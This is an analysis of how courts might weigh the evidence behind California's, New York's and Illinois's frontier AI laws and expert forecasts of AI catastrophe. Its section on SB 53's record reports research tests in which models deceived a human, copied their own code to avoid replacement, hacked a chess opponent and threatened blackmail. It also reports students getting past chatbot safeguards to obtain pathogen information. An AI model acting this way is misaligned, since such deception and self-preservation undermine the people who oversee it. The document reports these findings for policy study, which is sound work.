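California passed SB 976 in 2024 to protect children from what it called addictive features of social media. The legislature found that about 95 percent of 13- to 17-year-olds use at least one platform and that more than a third report using social media constantly. It also cited a Surgeon General's report that linked social media to poor sleep, depression and self-harm. NetChoice challenged almost all of the law. Courts have reached different results on different provisions, even though all the provisions rest on the same findings.

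A *Harvard Law Review* comment on the case, also titled *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, describes those results. In December 2024, Judge Edward Davila blocked limits on notifications at night and during school hours. He applied intermediate scrutiny and found the limits underinclusive because they restricted notifications from social media but not from other websites. Six months later, in *Paxton*, the Supreme Court was more tolerant of underinclusive laws, so California might now fare better on this point.

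In 2025 the Ninth Circuit applied intermediate scrutiny to a setting that lets parents stop strangers from interacting with their child. The court let it stand, satisfied that the setting "logically" served the goal of protecting children's mental health. The court blocked another setting, which lets parents hide the number of likes on a post. It considered that provision content-based because the provision hid a particular kind of information, and held that it failed strict scrutiny because it was not narrowly tailored.

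The law's main provision stops platforms from giving children personalized feeds without a parent's consent. After NetChoice failed to block it, Meta, TikTok and Google's YouTube brought their own suits, with sworn statements about how their systems work. Davila ruled against them too, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). One of Meta's experts explained that its system predicts how likely each user is to like a post, comment on it or finish a video. Davila concluded that such a feed reflects the user's own interests and expresses nothing on the company's behalf.

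The companies had not shown that their feeds were speech, so California did not have to justify the restriction, and Davila never tested the state's evidence of harm. He added that further evidence could change the result. *California's new teen social media law challenged in court* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the three companies returned to court in November 2026 to stop a California ban on addictive features for children before it took effect in January.

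The order could help a state defend limits on what AI models do. A language model also works by prediction, so a developer that explains its technology in detail might give the state its best argument that the output is no one's expression. But Davila treated a platform's written rules against hate speech or nudity as expressive because they reflected a moral judgment by people at the company. A developer would argue that the rules it trains a model to follow are expressive for the same reason.

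### How much a facial challenge has to prove

A lack of evidence can also hurt challengers, and more so since *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). NetChoice had challenged Florida and Texas laws that limited how platforms moderate content. It focused on the main feeds of the largest platforms and gave little attention to other services the laws might cover, such as Gmail, Etsy and Uber. The Supreme Court sent both cases back, holding that a court can strike down a law on its face only after working out everything the law covers and finding that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones.

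NetChoice had the same difficulty with California's rules on feeds. It did not even identify which platforms it thought the provision covered. The Ninth Circuit acknowledged that current doctrine may make the necessary showing "unrealistic," but still ruled against NetChoice.

The court has been more willing to allow facial challenges when a law seems to affect every company in the same way, as it did with AB 587's reports and the setting that hides likes. The *Harvard Law Review* comment criticizes the second decision because "feedback" could mean anything from an automated view count to a person's written comment, and the First Amendment might protect these differently. The comment also warns that legislators could make a law harder to challenge by wording it vaguely.

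A frontier AI law covers few companies and gives them largely similar duties, so a court might well allow a facial challenge without a huge record. A developer would then benefit from keeping the challenge facial, because in an as-applied challenge it would have to explain its own practices, and the state could ask for its internal test results.

### Harm and fit

The table compares the main provisions by the test each court used and the reason for the result.

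| Provision | Test | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data summaries (AB 2013) | *Central Hudson* | In force; xAI had not shown that it would probably win |
| Age checks (Texas) | Intermediate scrutiny | Upheld |
| Private-mode setting (SB 976) | Intermediate scrutiny | In force; it logically served the state's goal |
| Notification limits (SB 976) | Intermediate scrutiny | Blocked as underinclusive |
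| Setting to hide likes (SB 976) | Strict scrutiny | Blocked for poor tailoring |
| Reports on content categories (AB 587) | Strict scrutiny | Blocked for poor tailoring |
| Personalized feeds (SB 976) | None | In force; companies had not shown that the feeds were speech |

Courts blocked three of these seven provisions, each for poor fit rather than because the judges thought the harm or the state's interest was imaginary. Davila also blocked, as compelled speech, a requirement to publish statistics about children's use of social media. Seven provisions are too few to give a reliable rate, and four of them come from one statute.

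Courts applying intermediate scrutiny accepted common sense and familiar concerns about children as enough support for the technology laws they upheld. A state that predicts an AI catastrophe would probably need more evidence, because *Shrink Missouri* requires more for less familiar concerns.

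## What evidence did California and New York put behind their frontier AI laws?

A court reviewing a frontier AI law would probably start with what legislators had read and heard before they voted. California's lawmakers had a fair amount of material, much of it produced after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024.

### From a veto to an expert report

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required outside audits and prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) quotes his veto message at length. Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but insisted that any California rule "must be based on empirical evidence and science." He also warned that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill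 covered.

Newsom then commissioned a study from a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The group published its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025, about three months before the legislature passed SB 53. A developer could quote the veto message to show that even a governor who favored regulation had wanted better evidence. The state would answer that he commissioned the study to get that evidence and signed a milder bill afterward.

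SB 53 follows several of the group's conclusions:

- The group told policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what people already accept from older tools such as search engines. SB 53 accordingly leaves out risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in a substantially similar form.
- It recommended that developers disclose their risks and precautions, and compared the alternative to the tobacco industry's concealment of its own research.
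- It favored a system that combines mandatory incident reports from developers with voluntary reports from others. SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents too.
- It suggested protecting whistleblowers who report dangers even when nobody has broken a law.

The legislature departed from the report on other points. The group had emphasized independent evaluation, but legislators satisfied opponents by removing a requirement in an earlier version of SB 53 for independent audits starting in 2030. The group had also cautioned against thresholds based on company size, because small companies can build powerful models. SB 53's heaviest duties still apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

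These differences matter because evidence for one rule may not support another, as Indianapolis learned in its dispute with bookstores. The report is good evidence for disclosure and incident reporting, but a developer could use it to challenge the revenue threshold. California could reply that smaller frontier developers still have to publish basic information and report incidents, and that large companies can more easily afford the other requirements.

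### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of the following:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
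- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. A model qualifies as a frontier model if its developer used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train it.

Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks they find and protect unreleased model weights. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority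 within 24 hours. Large developers risk penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

California would have to prove enough danger to justify making companies write about it, but not that a particular model is too dangerous to sell, because the law does not set a safety standard or forbid the release of any model. The requirement that developers follow their own frameworks is easier to defend as a regulation of conduct, though a developer would object that the state forced it to make those promises.

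### The findings and the evidence behind them

SB 53 begins with 16 findings, but they contain little evidence of danger. The main finding is that "there is concern" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks through hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The legislature did not identify who is concerned or why. Another finding cites the California report and testimony from legislative hearings as reflecting advances that "could pose potential catastrophic risk." The legislature committed itself to very little by combining "could," "potential" and "risk." It also named no witness and described no testimony in that finding, so California would have to give the court a transcript or recording for the testimony to be of much use as evidence.

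The legislature's most concrete finding is that major developers already publish frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them report enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public. This supports a modest law, since requiring companies to do what most already do is not very burdensome. But a developer could use the same finding to argue that a law is unnecessary if companies already publish frameworks without one.

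The committee's analysis of SB 53, written for a hearing on September 11, 2025, has more of the evidence a court would want. It cites people's use of deepfakes to try to influence elections, and researchers' secret use of chatbots posing as humans to change opinions on Reddit. These events show that people misuse AI, but neither comes close to meeting the statute's definition of a catastrophe.

The test results are more relevant. In a classroom exercise at MIT, students without specialized training got around chatbots' safeguards and identified four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. The chatbots also explained methods for making the pathogens and named DNA-synthesis companies that might not screen orders. The exercise was evidence that models would provide dangerous information, but nobody tested whether the students could make anything with it. In a 2022 experiment, researchers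 altered a drug-discovery system to seek out toxicity, and it generated 40,000 potential chemical weapons in six hours. That system was a specialized tool, while the legislature was regulating large general-purpose models, so the experiment arguably supports Newsom's worry about small models better than it supports SB 53.

For the risk of losing control of AI, the committee relied on tests in which models deceived people or evaded restrictions. GPT-4 tried to hire a human to solve a puzzle designed to block bots, and claimed to have impaired vision when the person asked whether it was a bot. Another model, due for replacement, copied its code onto the computer intended for its successor. Models losing at chess sometimes hacked their opponent. When researchers told Claude 4 that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair, the model indicated that it would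 blackmail the engineer. The committee acknowledged that all of this happened in research settings and that experts disagreed considerably about the danger.

The committee also cited expert opinion, including the International AI Safety Report, to which nearly 100 experts from 30 countries contributed. Several hundred experts and company leaders had signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their signatures show that they were worried about extinction, but not how likely they thought it was or what evidence their worry was based on.

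Some of the analysis is analogy or assertion. The committee compared an AI system that pursues its goal too literally to the enchanted broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice," which illustrates the problem but is not evidence about AI. It also asserted, without citing a test, that a frontier model can guide a user in making a previously unknown deadly pathogen. Earlier in the same document, it had said more cautiously that models might enable untrained people to create biological weapons "at least in theory," a difference that a developer's lawyer would point out.

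California could also quote SB 53's opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it, objecting partly that it neglected the "very real risks" from small developers' models. They were arguing about which developers the bill should cover, and a developer challenging the law would dismiss the phrase as lobbying. But it would be awkward for the industry to argue in court that the risks are imaginary after calling them very real.

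Anthropic supported the bill, writing that without a law, competition could give developers growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. That prediction helps answer the argument that voluntary publication is enough. But Anthropic already published the kind of documents the law requires, so it had an interest in making its competitors do the same.

California has a reasonable argument that its record meets the *Turner* standard for a disclosure law. Legislators had tests of dangerous capabilities and a report by independent experts, and a court could find that they reasonably inferred from this evidence that companies should explain how they manage the risk. The record is much smaller than the one Congress compiled on cable television, and it contains little evidence about who would try to cause a catastrophe with AI or how often safeguards would stop them. Those gaps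 would matter more if the state were restricting what models may output.

### "Speculative and remote"

The most useful sentence for a developer to quote is in the committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for a May 27 hearing that year. The committee wrote that the risks of frontier models are "for the moment, speculative and remote," but that the consequences could be catastrophic or even existential.

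A developer would open its brief with the first half of that sentence, because "speculative" means nearly the same as "conjectural," the word *Turner I* uses for harm that is not enough to justify a law. It would add that the wording came from a committee considering regulation rather than a company trying to avoid it.

The state would first point out that the committee was comparing frontier models with automated systems that employers, hospitals and courts already use to make decisions about people. The committee had many examples of those systems causing harm, such as an algorithm that underestimated how sick Black patients were. Any danger that had not yet materialized would look speculative by comparison. In the same paragraph, the committee reported that researchers had found models deceiving people and that advanced AI could make it easier to create biological and chemical weapons.

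The state could also stress the words "for the moment." The committee wrote the paper before the working group finished its report, and the blackmail test appears only in the September analysis. But the state could not claim that the committee had changed its mind, because the September analysis still described loss of control and widespread harm by malicious users as "more speculative" than risks such as bias and deepfakes.

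A judge should not treat one sentence in a staff paper as the legislature's conclusion, especially since the enacted findings do not repeat it. In *Cruz*, Chief Justice Roberts refused to treat senators' stray remarks as evidence for the government, and the same caution should apply when a remark hurts the government's case. The sentence is more damaging if read as a fair summary of the evidence in May 2025. If the committee's staff had read the research and still considered the danger remote, California would need to explain why legislators could reasonably take it more seriously. Its best explanation is that the harm would be enormous, which raises the separate question of whether the government needs less proof when the predicted harm is graver.

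### New York's thinner statute

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 without any findings. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm," defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused by a weapon or by model conduct that would be a crime if a person did it. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Industry groups had objected to an earlier version, and the R Street Institute's *Multi association letter RAISE Act* (2025) criticized its "rigid" requirements for developers before release.

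Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers amend it, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley.

The amended law is much easier to defend because New York no longer has to justify keeping a model off the market. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026) replaced the ban on deployment with disclosure duties like California's and adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

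The amended law also has ten findings, most of them close copies of California's, including the reference to wildfire forecasting as a benefit of AI. New York's legislature left out the findings that mention the working group, its report and the hearings. It also shortened the finding about danger, which now refers to concern about "catastrophic risks" without mentioning hacking, biological attacks or loss of control. To learn which harm New York feared, a judge would have to look at the definition of catastrophic risk, which contains no evidence.

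New York could argue that it obviously relied on California's work, since it copied the results, and courts do let governments borrow evidence. But the village of Dix still had to produce some evidence for its nudity ban, even though it had copied the ban. New York would have a stronger argument if it could point to a hearing, a sponsor's memorandum or a floor debate in which legislators discussed the California report.

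The bill's sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, did cite evidence in public. In a press release on the New York State Senate website, they quoted the International AI Safety Report's warning about AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and mentioned the use of American models for surveillance in China and for scams. Another New York State Senate release, issued after the June 2025 vote, linked to the California report. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* quotes Gounardes comparing powerful AI without safeguards to a car with no brakes, and mentions OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help a novice create a known biological threat.

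Press releases and news articles are not part of a legislative record, and they don't prove that other legislators read the underlying research. The releases came too late to have influenced New York's vote in June 2025, but the state can point out that its legislators voted again in 2026, when the California report had been public for months.

The table sorts each state's evidence by type. It covers both states' findings, California's committee papers, and the public statements of the New York law's sponsors.

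| Type of evidence | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Observed events | Election deepfakes; chatbots posing as people on Reddit | Surveillance and scams, in a press release |
| Test results | Pathogen exercise; toxic molecules; models evading controls | None in the findings |
| Expert opinion | California report; International AI Safety Report; extinction statement | International AI Safety Report, in press releases |
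| Analogy | Tobacco research; "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" | A car with no brakes |
| Bare assertion | "There is concern" about three named dangers | "There is concern" about unnamed dangers |

### Can a state require disclosure to find out whether a danger exists?

Both states face what the International AI Safety Report calls an "evidence dilemma." If governments act early, their rules may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, they may act too late. The California working group's draft report proposed reducing this problem with rules that are based on existing evidence and generate more. According to the committee's background paper, the group recommended whistleblower protections, outside evaluations, public disclosure and incident reports.

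In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper and colleagues (2025) warn that requiring strong evidence before regulating can delay the rules needed to obtain that evidence. Developers run many of the most informative tests on their own models. If a state must prove the danger before it can require developers to share the results, it may never be able to prove it, and developers can then cite the lack of proof to argue against regulation.

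This argument and the working group's approach both support disclosure. Stricter rules, such as New York's original ban on deployment, are harder to assess. The working group's approach suggests collecting evidence first, while Casper and colleagues' warning is a reason not to require too much. But the need to collect evidence cannot by itself justify a ban, because a state can require a company to report its test results without keeping its product off the market.

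California could therefore defend SB 53 in court as a way to learn how dangerous frontier AI is, without having to prove that a catastrophe is likely. It would have to show that there is good reason to investigate, that developers have information the public and the government lack, and that the law would make some of it available to them. The findings support this defense, since the legislature wrote that it wanted a "robust and transparent evidence environment" and a way to alert policymakers to serious risks. *Turner II* suggests a court would reject a purpose invented during the lawsuit, but the legislature stated this one when it passed the law.

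One objection is that this reasoning could justify almost any compelled report, since governments are ignorant about many things. A state could order video game companies to report whether their games make players aggressive, or newspapers to assess whether their crime coverage causes panic. A state with no evidence of harm could even claim the greatest need for information. The Ninth Circuit seemed to have a similar worry about AB 587.

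This objection is serious, and California should answer it by accepting limits. A state should need independent evidence that a danger is plausible before it can require reports about it, and the reports should cover only that danger. California has such evidence in the tests its committee cited, while a legislature that merely wondered whether newspapers cause panic would have none. The reports should also contain information that the state cannot reasonably get another way, such as the results of tests on unreleased models.

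A court could also ask whether the law is likely to produce useful evidence, and SB 53's incident reports may not produce much. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. The fourth could reveal a problem before anyone is hurt, but it covers only a model that deceives its developer to undermine controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Legislators narrowed the definition late in the process to meet industry's concerns. New York's original bill would also have required reports of stolen model weights and failed safety controls that increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. The amended version follows California's narrower definition.

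The state should learn more from the risk assessments, because developers have to summarize their results whether or not anything has gone wrong. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must also review recent evidence every year and recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Its assignment is limited to keeping the law's coverage up to date and doesn't include deciding whether the state still needs the law. New York's new AI office has a broader task, because from 2028 it must report annually on relevant developments and recommend any changes to the law.

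If several years of honest reports showed that frontier models posed little danger, a developer would have a good argument that the states had learned what they wanted to know. A state that defends a law as a way to gather evidence should be prepared to repeal it if the evidence shows little danger.

### Illinois and outside audits

Neither California nor New York requires an outsider to check that the reports are accurate. Illinois does, through annual independent audits under its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) call this requirement a significant step beyond the other two laws in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audit requirement does not apply until January 1, 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

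The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the developer's framework. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the developer then sends a redacted report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, and publishes a redacted copy and a summary of the findings.

*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the audits test whether companies meet their own standards. An audit could therefore catch a developer that skipped biological risk tests it had promised, but might reveal little about one that met weak standards.

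Illinois would need evidence that audits help, and SB 315 has no findings that supply it. Illinois could borrow some material from the California committee's background paper. The paper cited the working group's draft, which argued that outside evaluators are more independent than a developer's staff. It also cited a KPMG survey of more than 1,800 companies, in which 91 percent of business leaders considered regular audits the most effective way to ensure ethical AI use. The survey measured executives' opinions about ethics, so it is weak evidence that an audit would prevent a catastrophe. Illinois could make a stronger case with examples of outside evaluators finding dangerous problems that a developer had missed.

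## What can expert forecasts of AI catastrophe prove when experts disagree?

The extinction statement that California's committee cited gave no probabilities, though many experts have. A state could offer their estimates in court as evidence that its fear of an AI catastrophe is more than conjecture, but the estimates vary widely. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy sees a 99 percent chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, considers the chance effectively zero.

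### Surveys of AI researchers

In the fall of 2023, the research group AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them (about 15 percent) responded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The survey asked some respondents for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment." The median answer was 5 percent. The mean was 16.2 percent, because a minority gave much higher numbers.

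Other respondents, chosen at random, got different versions of the question. The median was still 5 percent when the question had a limit of 100 years, but it was 10 percent when the question was about humans being unable to control advanced AI. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could destroy humanity, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. The wording probably affected the answers.

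A developer would cite criticism such as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, and would probably argue that worried researchers were more likely to respond. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers that argument well by noting that the survey invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent.

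But that answer creates a different problem for the state, because if people who had barely considered the question gave the same number as everyone else, the number may not reflect expertise. The 2025 survey on why experts disagree also found that many experts knew machine learning well but had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. AI Impacts itself describes the forecasts as rough estimates and sees little reason to think them highly reliable.

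### Tournaments and expert panels

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people had to explain their forecasts and try to persuade each other. Some were experts in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons, and the rest were "superforecasters," who have a record of accurate predictions about world events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate from the tournament of a roughly 3 percent chance of human extinction from AI this century. That was the experts' figure, and the superforecasters' median was below 1 percent.

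The Forecasting Research Institute later asked 22 people who disagreed about AI to work together to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports both sides' estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put it at 20 percent, while the skeptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent.

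In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. Assuming no new precautions, the experts on average estimated a 21.5 percent chance of a catastrophe from AI systems with dangerous capabilities and a 21 percent chance from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. With "pragmatic" precautions, both estimates fell to about 12 percent.

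A state's lawyers would be tempted to quote these figures because they are much higher than the tournament's. But Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something intangible, such as democracy. They acknowledge that panelists may have had different harms in mind. A developer would point out that 21 percent is therefore not an estimate of the chance of a million deaths. The study also did not specify the pragmatic precautions, so it cannot show that a particular law would produce the improvement.

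The newest forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys superforecasters, members of the public and a panel of 339 experts that it introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In May and June 2026 it asked how likely AI was to cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage by 2050. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports medians of 62 percent for experts, 70 percent for superforecasters and 35 percent for the public. Experts and superforecasters thought such an event, if it happened at all, had an even chance of happening by 2035.

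Of these forecasts, this one is closest to the harm that SB 53 addresses, and the superforecasters were slightly more worried than the experts. Its definition of harm differs from SB 53's in ways that help each side. SB 53 counts serious injuries as well as deaths and sets its property damage threshold at only $1 billion, so it covers some events that the panel's question left out. But the panel most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. A power grid failure caused by an AI model's error would probably fall outside SB 53's list of covered conduct.

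The same survey covered a far larger catastrophe, in which AI caused the deaths of more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress is slow through 2030 and 10 percent if it is rapid. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

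### Conditional forecasts of epidemics

Forecasts about biological weapons are more specific. For the Forecasting Research Institute's July 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert's estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting.

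Most participants did not expect a model to do that until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. A state could therefore argue that the higher estimate applies now.

A randomized trial later weakened that argument. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, and others could also use AI models from mid-2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 6.6 percent of the internet-only group completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2 percent of the group with AI, a difference that was not statistically significant.

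Before the results came out, Parry and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters and experts to predict them. The median forecast for the group with AI was 27 percent, about five times too high. Virologists did worst, predicting 40 percent. After seeing the results, 65 of the forecasters answered again, and their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Both estimates are close to the first study's baseline and well below 1.5 percent, even though a model had by then passed the virology test. The two studies asked different people slightly different questions, but the comparison suggests that a model passing the test was less alarming in practice than the first group had expected.

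*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) instead breaks the forecast into steps. Its model covers "lone wolf" attacks, in which one person or a very small group engineers a virus to start an epidemic. It estimates how many people have the relevant education, what share could make the virus, how many would be caught or fail, how many would try in a given year, how often an attack would become an epidemic, and how many people would die.

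Righetti estimated that about 89,000 people could carry out the technical work today, and that about 981,000 could if AI taught laboratory skills and helped with planning. Almost none of them would want to cause an epidemic, so Righetti put the annual chance of a lone-wolf epidemic at only about 0.15 percent today and 1 percent with AI's help. The range for the higher figure is 0.15 to 13 percent because so little is known about some of the steps. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave similar median estimates, with the risk rising from 0.1 to 0.6 percent.

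### Why the numbers differ

Much of the apparent disagreement disappears once the questions are side by side.

| Forecast | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, survey | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI | No limit | 5% |
| Saeri and colleagues, Delphi panel | 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm from dangerous AI capabilities | 2025–2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
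| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 panel | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage from AI | By 2050 | 62% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 panel | More than 10% of humanity killed by AI | By 2030 | 0.08% (slow progress) or 1% (rapid) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2025 study | Human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths | 2028 | 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI passes the virology test |
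| Righetti, scenario model | Lone-wolf epidemic | Per year | 0.15%, or 1% with AI help |

One person could consistently believe nearly every number in the table, because an event that kills 50 people is far more likely than one that kills 800 million, and either is more likely to happen by 2050 than by 2030.

Forecasts also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that organizers of a public event about AI risk at Harvard asked the audience almost the same extinction question that researchers answered in the 2023 survey. The median answer was about 50 percent, ten times the researchers' figure. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried about AI risk than most, and the same could be true of experts whom a legislative committee invites to testify.

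Small changes in a question can have even larger effects. Grace and colleagues describe an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Showing them the odds of other rare events lowered their estimates by a factor of nearly a million. In the 2023 survey itself, researchers gave AI an even chance of outperforming humans at every *task* by 2047. They did not expect an even chance of it being able to fully automate every *occupation* until 2116, though the two milestones are very similar.

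Pollsters can also misread their own questions. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its panel's first report and the launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, because it had misread a question that asked respondents to predict what panelists would later conclude rather than what would happen. A state that relies on a forecast should therefore put the full question in the legislative record along with the headline number.

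None of this explains the gap between 20 percent and 0.12 percent in the adversarial collaboration. Both sides were forecasting the same event by the same date, and their forecasts differed because they held different beliefs about the world.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that participants had badly underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance of this happening by then, and experts had given 8.6 percent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts gave them 24.6 percent.

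AI progress has continued to surprise forecasters. In a survey that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a skilled human 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

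The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurate the tournament's forecasters were on the short-term questions and how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was. The results therefore don't support an argument a state might make, that skeptics who underestimated AI's abilities have probably underestimated its dangers too.

Predicting a catastrophe requires more than knowing what AI will be able to do. A forecaster also has to judge whether anyone will misuse a model, whether safeguards will hold and how governments will react. In the Active Site trial, forecasters made the opposite mistake and overestimated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory. So past forecasts do not show whether a forecast of catastrophe is likely to be too high or too low.

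Waiting will not soon show which experts are right. Suppose one expert puts the annual chance of a major epidemic at 0.3 percent and another puts it at 1.5 percent. The first forecast implies about a 97 percent chance of ten years without an epidemic, and the second implies about 86 percent. Ten years without one would therefore favor the first expert only slightly. Forecasts of human extinction are even harder to test, because nobody would be alive to confirm a correct one.

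### Harms that nobody has listed

All these studies ask about dangers that somebody has already thought of. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, argue that this is the main weakness of current risk analysis for frontier AI. Insurers can model total losses from a known type of disaster as

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t),

where N(t) is the number of disasters up to time t and each Z is the loss from one of them. To use the formula, an analyst needs some idea of how large the losses could be, and therefore of what could go wrong. Analysts who look only at past disasters will tend to assume that the worst one so far is the worst possible, a mistake that the writer Nassim Taleb named after the Roman poet Lucretius.

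Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed stories of possible catastrophes and that a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate each one's probability and cost. They would repeat this many times to miss fewer dangers. The U.S. government already does something similar with terrorism. It has asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive cesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, though no such attack has happened.

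Under *Edenfield*, a state has to show that the harm it names is real, so it could not win a case by saying that the worst danger may be one nobody has thought of. It could use the scenario method to turn a vague fear into a specific harm a court can examine. But a vivid story can seem more likely than it is, even though each added detail makes it less likely. Carpenter and colleagues keep the storytellers and the underwriters independent, which should help, and they argue that the process can reduce exaggerated fears. An underwriter's estimate for an event with no precedent is still a judgment, and the state should present it as one.

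### What a legislature may reasonably infer

*Turner II* lets a legislature choose between conflicting predictions, but the choice must rest on reasonable inference. A state would not meet that standard if it adopted the 20 percent estimate because it was frightening, or because more of the invited witnesses agreed with it.

The state would be wiser to say that well-informed people disagree, and that many of them see a serious danger, than to choose a probability of catastrophe. That would help it defend a disclosure law as a way to gather evidence. The disagreement is decent evidence that the question needs investigating, but it does little to show that catastrophe is likely. It also leaves open how small a probability is enough when the harm would be enormous.

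A developer would respond that a survey only measures opinion. In *Cruz*, the Supreme Court gave little weight to a poll on whether donors expected political favors. AI researchers know much more about AI than poll respondents know about campaign finance, but a probability given without reasons has a similar weakness. If a researcher answers only "5 percent," a judge cannot tell what the estimate rests on, and the developer and the state have no reasoning to argue over.

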